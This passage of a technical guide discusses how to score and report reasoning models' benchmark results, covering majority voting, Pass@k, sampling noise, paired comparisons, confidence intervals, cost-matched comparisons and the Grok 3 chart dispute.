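| R1-Distill-1.5B, evolution strategies | 49.9 | 65.3 | 78.9 |

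For Qwen2.5-7B, majority voting reverses the order of the three versions. The gaps are small, though, and most of the 1-point lead of evolution strategies over GRPO on Maj@32 comes from two of the six tasks. For the R1-Distill model, GRPO added 5.2 points to averaged accuracy, 3.1 to Maj@32 and 0.6 to Pass@32. A paper that reported only averaged accuracy would make GRPO look clearly better than evolution strategies, although the two score about the same on Maj@32.

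A larger dispute concerns Pass@k. Yue and colleagues (2025) reported that models trained by reinforcement learning outperform their base models at k = 1 but fall behind by k = 256. Many researchers took this as evidence that the training only makes a model more likely to give answers its base model could already reach. Wen and colleagues attributed the result to the choice of metric, while ProRL, which describes a model trained by reinforcement learning for longer than usual, attributed it to too little training.

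Chen Yang (2026), in *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, checked whether these crossovers exceed the noise. Of nine public models tested with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens, only one showed a crossover that narrowly exceeded the noise, and none did after correction for multiple tests. The token limit could create or hide a crossover because the base models ran out of tokens more often. At a limit of about 8,000 tokens, 30.6% of one base model's outputs were cut off, compared with 12.2% for its trained version.

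In a test with 32,000 tokens and 1,060 new competition problems, two 1.5-billion-parameter models fell behind their base model at between 11 and 63 samples, but two 7-billion-parameter models did not fall behind. In training experiments on another small model, all four GRPO versions fell behind at about 200 samples and stayed behind up to 4,096.

Chen Yang traced the losses to the 2% to 3% of problems that the base model occasionally solved and the trained model never did. More than 99% of the trained model's outputs on these problems ended normally, but they repeated the same wrong answer. Training could raise accuracy on one problem and lower it on another that had looked equally hard. The base model solved each of two AIME 2024 problems in 14 of 128 attempts. After training, ProRL solved one in 105 of 128 attempts and the other in none.

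Such losses should affect Maj@k much less than Pass@k, because a majority vote usually already fails on a problem that the model solves only once in a hundred attempts. On the first of the two AIME problems, by contrast, 105 of the 128 answers are correct, so a majority vote over all 128 is guaranteed to be right.

Other papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how general the trade-off is. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* attributes the crossovers to training that makes a language model almost certain to solve some problems but less likely to solve others. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* proves a stronger result for a simplified model in which problems share a fixed set of solution strategies. In that setting, once the strategies specialise, any update that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem.

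Real training may not satisfy those assumptions, and the starting point seems to matter. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning slightly lowered pass@32 when it followed training on worked solutions, but raised both pass@1 and pass@32 when it started directly from a pretraining checkpoint.

Pure sharpening also can't explain cases in which training changes the most common answer from wrong to right. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base without an answer key, using the majority answer as the reward. On problems outside the training set, the majority answer changed from wrong to right about three times as often as resampling alone would produce.

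This is possible because each update combines many problems, and the model's behaviour on any one problem depends mostly on the other problems. A problem's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the measured change in the model's output on it. In the first training batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 problems, but the combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. The errors pointed in unrelated directions and largely cancelled out, while the correct rewards reinforced one another. Training with the answer key still led to higher majority-vote accuracy by the end.

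Wilson and colleagues also cite TTRL, an earlier method that uses majority-vote rewards. On MATH-500, TTRL raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's Maj@64 from 66.4% to 85.2%. After training, even the model's averaged accuracy was higher than its original Maj@64. This result is weaker evidence against pure sharpening than it appears, because the baseline is doubtful. Liu and colleagues gave the same untrained model the bare question and it scored 69.0% with one greedy answer, so adaptation to the prompt may account for some of the gain. Leaked problems may also have contributed.

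*Beyond Reasoning* (2026) tested models on factual questions, which they answered directly, without a chain of thought. Reinforcement learning improved accuracy, but voting over 8 to 64 samples had no meaningful effect in any setting. If a model's most common answer to a factual question is wrong, sampling more answers rarely helps, but training can make the correct answer more likely.

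## Testing whether a difference between models exceeds the noise

Several of the reversals between single-answer and majority-vote scores rest on gaps of only a few problems, so they could be due to chance. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) distinguishes prediction noise, the variation in a score that comes from sampling the model's answers, from data noise, the variation that comes from the choice of problems. A tester can measure prediction noise directly by running the test again with a new random seed. Rerunning the same problems doesn't measure data noise, and sampling more answers per problem doesn't reduce it.

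### The variance of averaged accuracy

Suppose a model answers each of Q problems k times. Let p be its solve rate on a problem, meaning the probability that one sampled answer is correct. If the problems are a random draw from a large supply of similar ones and the samples are independent, the variance of averaged accuracy is

variance = B/Q + W/(Qk)

Here B is the variance of p from one problem to another, and W is the average of p(1 − p) over the problems. Data noise contributes B/Q to the variance of the score, and prediction noise contributes W/(Qk). The square root of their sum is the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the score. B and W always add up to μ(1 − μ), where μ is the model's average accuracy.

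For example, take a model that always solves a quarter of the problems, never solves another quarter, and solves the remaining half 50% of the time. Its average accuracy is 50%, and B and W are both 0.125. On a test of 30 problems, the standard errors are as follows:

| Samples per problem | For these 30 problems alone (points) | For new problems of the same kind (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
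| 4 | 3.2 | 7.2 |
| 16 | 1.6 | 6.7 |
| 64 | 0.8 | 6.5 |
| Unlimited | 0 | 6.5 |

With 64 samples per problem, a 95% confidence interval is about ±1.6 points for these 30 problems but about ±13 points for similar problems in general.

A tester can calculate the larger standard error from a log by dividing the standard deviation of the per-problem accuracies by √Q. This includes both kinds of noise. The usual mistake is to treat all the answers as independent. In the example, that would mean using 1,920 answers and getting a standard error of 1.1 points instead of the correct 6.5. *evalci* (2026), which presents a Python library for comparing models, notes that standard errors can more than triple once the calculation accounts for repeated answers to the same item.

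A contest's problems are only approximately a random draw. AIME's setters deliberately include both easy and hard problems, so two years' contests are probably more alike than two random sets of 30 would be. B/Q may therefore overstate the data noise somewhat.

### Two samples per problem or 64?

Bay and Yearick reach the same result through the design effect, an idea from survey research. Interviewing five members of one household tells a pollster less than interviewing five strangers, because people who live together tend to be alike. In the same way, k answers to one problem are worth only

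k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

answers to separate problems. Here ρ is Liu's correlation between two answers to the same problem, which equals B/(B + W). As k grows, this number approaches 1/ρ and never exceeds it.

In the example, ρ is 0.5, so 64 answers to one problem give about as precise an estimate of the model's general accuracy as single answers to two different problems. Brown and colleagues released logs with 10,000 answers per problem, in which ρ was between 0.41 and 0.61 for two Llama-3 models on GSM8K and MATH. The 10,000 answers to each problem were therefore equivalent to between 1.6 and 2.5 independent ones.

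Bay and Yearick conclude that a tester should draw about two samples per problem and use the rest of the budget to test more problems. Where enough problems exist, collecting the 1,920 answers from 960 problems with two samples each would reduce the standard error for new problems from 6.5 points to 1.4.

In *The Markovian Thinker*, Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025) give seemingly opposite advice, recommending at least 64 samples per problem, with error bands. They generated 512 answers to each AIME 2025 problem with a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model. To see how much the average varied, they drew k of those answers per problem at random, with replacement, and repeated this 5,000 times. The average varied by several percentage points with 16 answers per problem but was tightly concentrated with 128.

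Their procedure redraws the answers but keeps the same 30 problems, so it measures only prediction noise. That is the right measure for finding a model's score on AIME 2025 itself, and in the example 64 samples cut that error from 6.5 points to 0.8. Bay and Yearick's recommendation is also sound, because they are estimating how well a model does on a whole class of problems, and for that purpose 64 samples are hardly better than two.

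Aghajohari and colleagues give the variance as p(1 − p)/(Qk), where p is the overall accuracy. This formula overstates the error for a fixed set of problems, because it uses B + W where only W belongs, and it greatly understates the error for new problems. At the model's AIME 2025 accuracy of 23.6%, it gives a standard deviation of 0.7 points for 128 samples, whereas the standard deviations in their main results, which they obtained by redrawing answers, were all below 0.4 points.

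### How much scores vary between runs

Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, measured prediction noise in a 1.5-billion-parameter model they had trained to check its own reasoning. They drew 128 answers per problem and split them into 16 sets of eight to simulate 16 runs of the test. On AIME 2024, accuracy averaged 27.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.0 points between sets. On 83 AMC problems, it averaged 62.3%, with a standard deviation of 0.9 points. Their original result on the AMC problems, from a single set of eight answers per problem, was 60.5%, two standard deviations below the mean.

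These figures can also be used to estimate the data noise. A standard deviation of 2.0 points with 30 problems and eight samples per problem implies a W of about 0.10. At an accuracy of 27.7%, B + W is 0.20, so B is also about 0.10, close to the value in the example. The standard error from the choice of problems is then about 6 points, three times the figure after the ± sign.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* tested nine models with 20 random seeds each, drawing one answer per problem for each seed. It reports a standard deviation between seeds of 5 to 15 percentage points. AIME has 30 problems, so if the answers are independent, the standard deviation can't exceed 9.1 points. The 15-point figure may be the range between the best and worst seeds. The spreads in the paper's main results, from ten seeds per model, are more plausible. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-1.5B, for example,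 scored 28.7% ± 4.8 on AIME 2024 and 22.3% ± 5.2 on AIME 2025.

The 6-point drop between the two years is not by itself evidence that the older problems had leaked, because the standard error of the difference between two such contests is almost 9 points once data noise is included.

The ± values describe the spread of single runs, and the average of ten runs is more precise by a factor of √10. DeepScaleR, a version of the same model with further reinforcement learning, scored 37.0% ± 6.6 on AIME 2024. Although the two models' ranges overlap, the standard errors of their averages are only 2.1 and 1.5 points. The 8.3-point gap is therefore about 3.2 times its standard error, and chance in the sampled answers is unlikely to explain it. For Open-RS2, another retrained version, the gap was 2.6 points with a standard error of 2.9, which is well within the noise. The paper concludes that DeepScaleR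 was the only one of these retrained models with robust gains across tests, and recommends at least ten seeds on small tests.

Averages over only a few runs can easily mislead. *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), which describes a Microsoft reasoning model, warns that average accuracy on AIME 2025 can differ between two sets of five runs. With a standard deviation of 5.2 points per run, the difference between two five-run averages of the same model has a standard deviation of 3.3 points.

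Noise in the scores also makes rankings unstable. In Hariri and colleagues' study of 20 reasoning models, ranking by one sampled answer per problem ordered about a tenth of the model pairs differently than the 80-sample average did. Even the best ranking method on each contest, which usually also used the models' greedy answers, reached a Kendall's tau of only 0.78 to 0.86 with the 80-sample ranking.

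With the four contests pooled into one test of 120 problems, ranking models by a single sample per problem reached an agreement of 0.865, which leaves about 13 pairs of models in the wrong order. Average agreement stayed almost the same with random groups of 5, 10 or 15 models.

*Don't Pass@k* (Hariri, Samandar and colleagues, ICLR 2026) counted how many samples a ranking of 11 models needed to settle on the 80-sample order. Ranking by averaged accuracy took about 27 samples per problem on BrUMO and 44 on HMMT, while ranking by Pass@k took about 49 and 70. The reference ranking in both studies comes from the same problems, so none of these figures includes data noise. A ranking on next year's contest would probably agree less well with the reference.

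### Comparing two models problem by problem

Two models that take the same test face the same easy and hard problems, so much of the data noise cancels when one subtracts their scores. To benefit from this, the tester has to calculate the difference on each problem first. Here are the averaged accuracies of two invented models on six problems:

| Problem | Model A | Model B | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
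| 1 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Model A leads by 8.3 points on average. The six differences have a standard deviation of 7.5 points, and dividing by √6 gives a standard error of 3.1 points. Calculating a standard error for each model and combining them as if the models had taken different tests would give 24 points, because each model's accuracy varies far more from problem to problem than the difference between the models does.

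In general, the variance of the paired difference is

D/Q + (W₁ + W₂)/(Qk)

where D is the variance of the difference in solve rates across problems, and W₁ and W₂ are the two models' values of W. Suppose that both models have the B and W of the earlier example and that their solve rates have a correlation of 0.8 across problems. D is then 0.05, and on 30 problems the standard errors of the difference are:

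| Samples per problem | Unpaired (points) | Paired (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12.9 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| 64 | 9.2 | 4.2 |

Extra samples help much more in a paired comparison, because pairing removes most of the data noise and leaves mostly prediction noise, which sampling can reduce. This is a reason to draw ten or more samples per problem when comparing models, even if the aim is to learn about problems outside the test. Going from 10 to 64 gains less than a point here.

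*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives the paired formulas for language-model tests and versions for related questions, such as several about the same text. It recommends publishing the difference between each pair of models with its standard error and the correlation between their scores, because readers can't work these out from two separate error bars. It also advises against changing the sampling temperature just to reduce noise. A lower temperature may give steadier scores, but it also changes the distribution of answers being scored.

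Comparing many models raises the risk of finding a difference where none exists. Twenty equally good models form 190 pairs, and at the usual 5% threshold, an average of 9.5 pairs would appear to differ. The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the threshold by the number of comparisons. For 190 pairs, a gap would have to exceed about 3.7 standard errors instead of 1.96.

Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, extends the paired method to any number of language models by fitting one statistical model to all their scores, with an effect for each language model and a random effect for each question. With two language models, this gives the same answer as the paired formula. Mandujano Reyes applied it to six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions in 14 subjects, and argues that claims about which model ranks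 higher need both pairing and a correction for multiple comparisons.

### Bootstrap and Bayesian intervals

A bootstrap estimates the noise by resampling the test results and needs no formula for the variance. To compare two models, it works as follows:

1. Draw Q problems at random from the test, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. For each problem drawn, take both models' stored results on it.
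3. Calculate the difference between the models' average scores.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and sort the differences.
5. Cut off the lowest and highest 2.5%. What remains is a 95% interval.

Drawing whole problems keeps the comparison paired and captures both kinds of noise. Also redrawing the answers within each problem would count the prediction noise twice. With only 30 problems, the interval is slightly too narrow. Redrawing only the answers, as *The Markovian Thinker* does, usually gives a much narrower interval still, so a published bootstrap interval is hard to interpret unless the paper says what the researchers resampled.

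*Don't Pass@k* offers a Bayesian alternative that needs no resampling. It starts from the assumption that every solve rate between 0 and 1 is equally likely and updates this with the observed answers. If c of n answers to a problem are correct, the estimated solve rate is

m = (c + 1)/(n + 2)

and its variance is m(1 − m)/(n + 3). The estimate for the test is the average of m over the problems, and its variance is the sum of the problem variances divided by Q². To compare two models, one divides the gap between their estimates by the square root of the sum of their variances. A result of 1.645 corresponds to 95% confidence that the higher-scoring model really is better on these problems.

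The simple formula understates the uncertainty on problems that a model solves every time. If all eight answers are correct, it gives a variance of zero, as though the solve rate were known to be exactly 1. The Bayesian method estimates the solve rate at 0.9, with a standard deviation of 0.09.

The added counts pull every estimate toward 1/2. Ranking by the Bayesian estimate gives the same order as ranking by averaged accuracy if all the models have the same number of samples, but the order can differ if they don't. For example, an average of 80% from four samples per problem becomes 70%, while an average of 75% from 64 samples per problem becomes 74%.

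Hariri and colleagues tested the method on 11 simulated models with known solve rates on 30 problems. With 80 samples per problem, the plain ranking reversed two models whose true accuracies were 60.8% and 62.1%, and it gave different ranks to two models with identical true accuracies. When they let neighbouring models share a rank unless the difference between them reached 95% confidence, the reversed pair tied, as did several others.

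They also suggest the simpler rule of not naming a winner while the two models' intervals overlap. This is stricter than necessary. If both models have the same standard error, their 95% intervals stop overlapping only when the gap between their scores reaches 3.9 standard errors, whereas a direct test of the difference at the 5% level requires a gap of 2.8.

The Bayesian interval covers only prediction noise. It treats the problems as fixed, so it doesn't need pairing, but it can't show whether the better model would also score higher on other problems. A bootstrap over problems or the paired standard error can address that.

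### The noise in majority-vote accuracy

If each problem gets one majority vote over k sampled answers, with ties broken at random, its result is either 0 or 1. The variance for new problems is then M(1 − M)/Q, where M is the true Maj@k, so k affects the total variance only by changing M. But k also changes how that variance divides between prediction noise and data noise. As k grows, the result on almost every problem settles at 0 or 1, so prediction noise fades and data noise makes up most of the variance.

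The earlier example shows the effect if the wrong answers never agree on the problems that the model solves half the time. The true Maj@k then rises from 50% to 75%. These are the standard errors in points on 30 problems:

| Samples per problem | Averaged accuracy, these problems | Averaged accuracy, new problems | Maj@k, these problems | Maj@k, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.5 | 9.1 | 6.5 | 9.1 |
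| 5 | 2.9 | 7.1 | 4.7 | 8.6 |
| 9 | 2.2 | 6.8 | 1.7 | 8.0 |
| 25 | 1.3 | 6.6 | 0.0 | 7.9 |

With 25 votes per problem, the tester could rerun the whole test many times and get the same score every time, but a different set of 30 similar problems would typically shift the score by about 8 points. Averaged accuracy has less data noise here because it gives partial credit for problems the model sometimes solves, while majority vote marks each problem as simply right or wrong.

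Adding samples to the vote reduces prediction noise more slowly on problems where two answers are almost equally common. In the toy case, where the correct answer has probability 0.45 and a wrong answer has 0.40, a vote over 64 samples is right only about 67% of the time. Three such problems in a test of 30 would alone give Maj@64 a standard error of 2.7 points between runs. Averaging the vote over subsets of a larger answer pool reduces this noise, but not the data noise.

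The bootstrap over problems works unchanged for Maj@k, because each problem is resampled together with its vote score. The closed-form Bayesian interval can't be used for Maj@k, because it applies only to weighted averages of the answer probabilities, and a majority vote isn't one.

When the majority vote on each problem is scored right or wrong, a paired comparison of two models depends only on the problems that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. If the models are equally good, each is equally likely to win any such problem. Suppose that on a test of 30 problems, one model wins four of these and the other wins one. The first model leads by 10 percentage points, but equally good models would split five such problems at least this unevenly 37.5% of the time. On a test of 500 problems, a 10-point lead from 80 wins and 30 losses would happen by chance less than once in 100,000 times.

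Even five wins and no losses would happen by chance 6.25% of the time. The smallest lead that passes the usual 5% threshold is six wins and no losses, a difference of 20 percentage points on 30 problems.

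## Choosing a score and reporting it

A score is useful when it matches how the system will run. The wrong score can lead to choosing the wrong model, because voting can reverse the ranking of two models.

| How the system will run | Score that matches |
|---|---|
| It gives one sampled answer | Averaged accuracy, at the system's own sampling settings |
| It gives one answer at temperature 0 | Greedy accuracy |
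| It draws k answers and returns the most common | Maj@k, with the same k |
| It draws k candidates, and a reliable check picks out a correct one | Pass@k |
| It answers the same question many times, and every answer matters | A stability score such as G-Pass@k |

Pass@k needs a check that rarely accepts wrong answers. Suppose a model writes a correct program in 1% of its attempts, and 5% of its wrong programs also pass the available tests. Pass@500 is then above 99%, but only about 17% of the programs that pass the tests are correct, so a user who picks one at random will usually get a wrong one.

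### When answers cannot be counted

Majority voting works only when answers can match. Two correct proofs, essays or programs almost never have the same text, so a plain count would give each one vote. Several methods can replace the plain count.

For code, the system can choose a program by running tests. Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, used 167 problems from LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark that gives the model a few public tests per problem and hides the rest. They had Gemini 2.5 Flash write 12 more tests for each problem, modelled on the public ones, and kept the program that passed the most tests.

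Selecting programs with the hidden tests raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's score from 62.2% with one program to 77.8% with eight. The second figure is Pass@8 because the hidden tests also decide the grade, so a programmer without access to them should expect a lower score.

Another substitute is minimum-Bayes-risk selection, which picks the candidate that is most similar, on average, to all the others. Hariri and colleagues show that majority voting is a special case in which similarity is 1 for identical answers and 0 otherwise. With a measure that allows partial similarity, the method also works on free text. It can require a lot of computation, since 64 candidates form 2,016 pairs.

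A system can also have a second model score each candidate and keep the one with the highest score. Hariri and colleagues warn that the results can get worse as candidates are added, because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong answer that the second model scores too highly. Language models used as judges also tend to favour longer answers and answers in certain positions.

Finally, a model can read all the attempts and write a new answer. *ParaThinker* (2025), which trains models to do this, reports accuracy 4.3% higher than majority voting for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.0% higher for a 7-billion-parameter one.

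*HeavySkill* (2026) also reports better results than voting. In its test of 10,000 questions with 16 attempts each, rereading the attempts often produced a correct answer even when fewer than half of them were correct. Voting may also have answered some of these questions correctly, because a correct answer can win with less than half of the votes.

None of these results should be labeled Maj@k. A tester can compare two selection rules by applying both to the same stored answers, so that differences in sampling don't affect the result. The comparison should also include the compute used by any scoring model.

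### Comparing scores at equal cost

Maj@k uses about k times as many output tokens as a single answer. The samples can run at the same time, so the user may wait only as long as the slowest one takes, but every sample adds to the cost. ARC Prize's *Which AI reasoning model is best* observes that stacking such methods raises accuracy but sharply reduces efficiency, so it plots accuracy against cost.

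The extra tokens could instead go into one longer answer. A fair comparison gives both methods the same total, as in this invented example:

| Method | Output tokens per problem | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One short answer | 4,000 | 60 |
| Vote over 4 short answers | 16,000 | 66 |
| One long answer | 16,000 | 70 |
| Vote over 16 short answers | 64,000 | 72 |
| Vote over 4 long answers | 64,000 | 76 |

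A chart that showed only the vote over 16 short answers and the single long answer would make voting look better, although the vote uses four times as many tokens. With a budget of 16,000 tokens, the single long answer scores higher than a vote over short ones, and with 64,000, voting over long answers scores higher than voting over short ones. The tester should count the tokens the model generates, including hidden reasoning and cut-off outputs, because most answers stop well before the limit.

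Measured comparisons have had mixed results. With 16,000 thinking tokens per problem, *Does Thinking More always Help?* (2025) got about 22% more accuracy from several parallel chains of thought than from one chain extended by prompting the model to keep thinking, and about 47% more than from one chain forced to an exact length. Both single-chain methods are weak baselines because they make the model continue after it would normally have stopped. The advantage over ordinary thinking was 10.1%, but ordinary thinking didn't use the whole budget.

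*Reasoning Cache* (2026) found the opposite with a 4-billion-parameter model trained to use a large token budget. The model reasons, summarises its progress and continues from the summary. On IMO-AnswerBench, a set of olympiad problems with short answers, a vote over 16 answers of 16,000 tokens each did significantly worse than a single chain of reasoning that used the same 256,000 tokens in total. Adding voting to the method still improved its results.

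The benefit of voting also depends on the task. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested Gemma 3 models on long tasks made up of many small steps. At each turn, the researchers compared a chain of thought with a majority vote over answers without one, using the same number of tokens. Voting helped only slightly, and far less than the chain of thought.

Mirtaheri, Edelman and colleagues (2025) prove in *Let Me Think!* that the gap can be exponential on some problems about whether two points in a network are connected. When a chain is too short to solve a yes-or-no problem, its answer may be little better than a guess. If each answer has a 50.1% chance of being right, a majority vote needs about 680,000 answers to be right 95% of the time.

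Some comparisons don't hold token use equal. *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking* (2025) matched waiting time instead. Parallel answers from a model that skipped its long reasoning did better than parallel answers with reasoning cut short to take a similar time. They also beat a single answer with full reasoning, and arrived much sooner. This matters when time is short, but it doesn't show that voting uses fewer tokens.

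Gu and colleagues compared independent and sequential sampling using the same number of solutions. On AIME 2025, a vote over independent answers beat repeated attempts in which the model was given its earlier answers. But on programming problems, the models used far fewer thinking tokens once they had an earlier solution, averaging under 2,000 by the eighth attempt in the longest conversations. Matching the number of solutions can therefore give independent sampling a larger token budget.

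The same experiment shows why the votes in Maj@k should come from separate runs. On one AIME problem with the answer 735, Qwen3-14B gave 147 as its seventh answer and then repeated almost the same solution as its eighth. Majority voting over such sequences of answers did not improve accuracy.

### The Grok 3 charts

In February 2025, xAI published a chart that compared its new Grok 3 models with OpenAI's o3-mini on AIME 2025, a contest only a week old. xAI's *Grok 3 Beta* (2025) gave Grok 3's score as 93.3% and labelled it cons@64, meaning a vote over 64 answers. The score for o3-mini came from single answers. Data Phoenix's *The recently launched Grok 3 is already a subject of controversy* reports the scores that xAI gave for both methods:

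| Model on AIME 2025 | Single answer (%) | Vote over 64 answers (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 3, reasoning mode | 77.3 | 93.3 |
| Grok 3 mini, reasoning mode | 82 | 90.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 86.6 | not shown |

With one answer per question, o3-mini scored higher than both of xAI's Grok models. Majority voting raised both Grok models above o3-mini's single-answer score and reversed their order relative to each other.

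LatestLY's *Grok 3 Benchmarks Misleading* (2025) quotes the argument that followed on X. Boris Power of OpenAI accused the Grok team of cheating and wrote that o3-mini was "better in every eval". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, replied, "We just used the same method you guys used."

An earlier example is OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs*, the announcement of its o1 model, which showed single-answer accuracy as solid bars and the result of a vote over 64 samples as a shaded region. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* noted in December 2024 that readers often missed what the shading meant.

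Data Phoenix points out, however, that OpenAI had used the two scores to show that o3-mini with one answer could beat the older o1 even when o1 used voting. That comparison put OpenAI's new model at a disadvantage, while xAI's comparison gave its new models an advantage.

Another participant, who posts as Teortaxes, thought Grok looked good and that o3-mini's "high" setting deserved more scrutiny. That is a reasonable point about compute, since a single answer at high effort may use far more tokens than one at medium effort. The comparison also left out the compute used for 64 Grok answers.

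Babuschkin was right that OpenAI had drawn bars this way, but that doesn't make a majority vote comparable with a single answer. Power's claim was too broad because, according to *Grok 3 Scales Up*, Grok 3 mini in its usual mode beat o3-mini at high effort on AIME 2024, GPQA and LiveCodeBench, so the order of the models depended on the test.

The AIME 2025 result was also less certain than either side implied. o3-mini led Grok 3 mini by 4.6 points, or about one and a half problems out of 30. The previous section's example of a paired comparison on 30 problems had a standard error of 5 points with ten samples per problem. With the same standard error, even o3-mini's 9.3-point lead over the larger Grok model would fall just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

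### How newer announcements label scores

Some later announcements identify the system and its effort level more clearly. For Grok 4, released in July 2025, Scientific American gives separate results on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge. The model scored 25.4% alone and 38.6% with tools, while Grok 4 Heavy, a more expensive product that runs several agents, scored 44.4%.

Onyx Digital Intelligence's *The table was honest*, a blog post from August 2026, describes the launch table for Grok 4.6. The table covers ten tests and gives the effort level beside the xAI models, as in "Grok 4.6 High". Competitors have the best score on seven of the ten tests. According to a footnote, the competitors' scores are the best that their developers or others have published.

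That rule favors competitors, because the highest of several noisy results tends to be too high. It also means readers can't tell whether every score in a row used the same prompt, number of samples and token limit. The table shows that readers can know the effort level and still not know how many answers were used to calculate a score, though one company's table may not reflect what the whole industry does.

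A product may also sample several answers internally and return only one. When ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3, it had to set the number of samples as well as the reasoning effort. ARC Prize notes that outsiders can't be sure which methods each laboratory's system uses. For such a product, "Pass@1" means the accuracy of one response from the whole system, and that response may already be the result of a vote. The best available sign of how much computation a response used is its cost.

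### When to add a stability score

Averaged accuracy can hide how often a model fails on problems it can usually solve. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?*, propose G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a fraction τ of k samples are correct. If c of n stored answers are correct, its value on one problem is

G-Pass@k(τ) = Σ C(c, j) × C(n − c, k − j) / C(n, k)

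where j runs from τk, rounded up, to k. As τ approaches 0, this becomes Pass@k. At τ = 1, all k answers must be correct. At τ = 0.5, it is close to the strict-majority score and, like that score, should not be called Maj@k.

The strictest version, which requires every sampled answer to be correct, can score far below averaged accuracy. If 45 of 48 stored answers to a problem are correct, averaged accuracy on that problem is 94%, but a random set of 16 of those answers has only a 29% chance of containing no errors.

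Liu and colleagues drew 48 answers per problem on LiveMathBench, the competition set they built:

| Model | Greedy accuracy (%) | At least 8 of 16 correct (%) | All 16 correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 81.1 | 83.6 | 69.5 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 72.7 | 74.9 | 40.1 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 51.7 | 47.3 | 29.0 |
| Mistral-Large-Instruct-2411 | 41.6 | 39.4 | 32.9 |

Qwen2.5-72B led the Mistral model by 10 points on greedy accuracy but trailed it by 4 points when all 16 answers had to be correct. This reversal would matter for a tutoring program that answers the same question for many students and shows each student one answer. It matters much less if the program takes a vote, because voting can remove occasional errors.

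A tester can compute the score using only the correctness labels of stored answers, without sampling more. Liu and colleagues recommend storing at least 3 × k answers, because their estimates fluctuated with smaller pools.

### What to report

The table below lists what a reader needs to interpret or recompute a score. The entries describe an invented model on an invented contest of 30 new problems, each with a whole-number answer from 0 to 999. Using new problems avoids known leaks, and the scores are low enough that the test is not saturated.

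| Item | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Model and test | Model X, version of 1 November 2026; 30 problems published on 10 November |
| Prompt | Zero-shot; the model's own chat template; "Solve the problem and put the final answer in a box."; full text released |
| Decoding | Temperature 0.6, top-p 0.95; 16-bit weights; software version and random seeds released |
| Token limit | 32,768 output tokens; 40 of the 1,920 outputs reached it |
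| Samples | n = 64 stored answers per problem; k = 16 votes |
| Grader | Last boxed whole number, compared with the key; a reviewer read all 48 invalid outputs and found no correct answer |
| Invalid answers | 48 outputs (2.5%); wrong for averaged accuracy; no vote in Maj@16, but each uses one of the 16 places |
| Ties | A correct answer tied with others for first place scores 1/t, where t is the number of tied answers |
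| No valid answer in a subset | Scores 0 |
| Averaged accuracy (avg@64) | 62%, with a 95% interval of 49% to 75% for similar problems |
| Maj@16 | 72%, with a 95% interval of 57% to 87%; exact average over all subsets of 16 |
| Cost | 11,000 output tokens per answer on average, so 176,000 per vote; at $2 per million tokens, about 2 cents and 35 cents |
| Released data | Full outputs, and the count of every answer to each problem |

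For a problem whose correct answer is 204, the released counts might be 31 samples that answered 204, 22 that answered 68, 6 that answered 17, and 5 that were invalid. From these counts, a reader can recompute all the scores and try other rules for ties or invalid answers. Gui and colleagues recommend releasing such counts whenever possible.

A deployed system also has to pick one of the tied answers, and it needs a fallback for when no sample gives a valid answer.

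If an abstract or chart has room for only one line, it can read "Model X, zero-shot, temperature 0.6: 62% averaged over 64 answers (11,000 tokens each); 72% with a vote over 16 (176,000 tokens)." A chart that also shows a competitor should use the same score for both models and leave any missing result blank.
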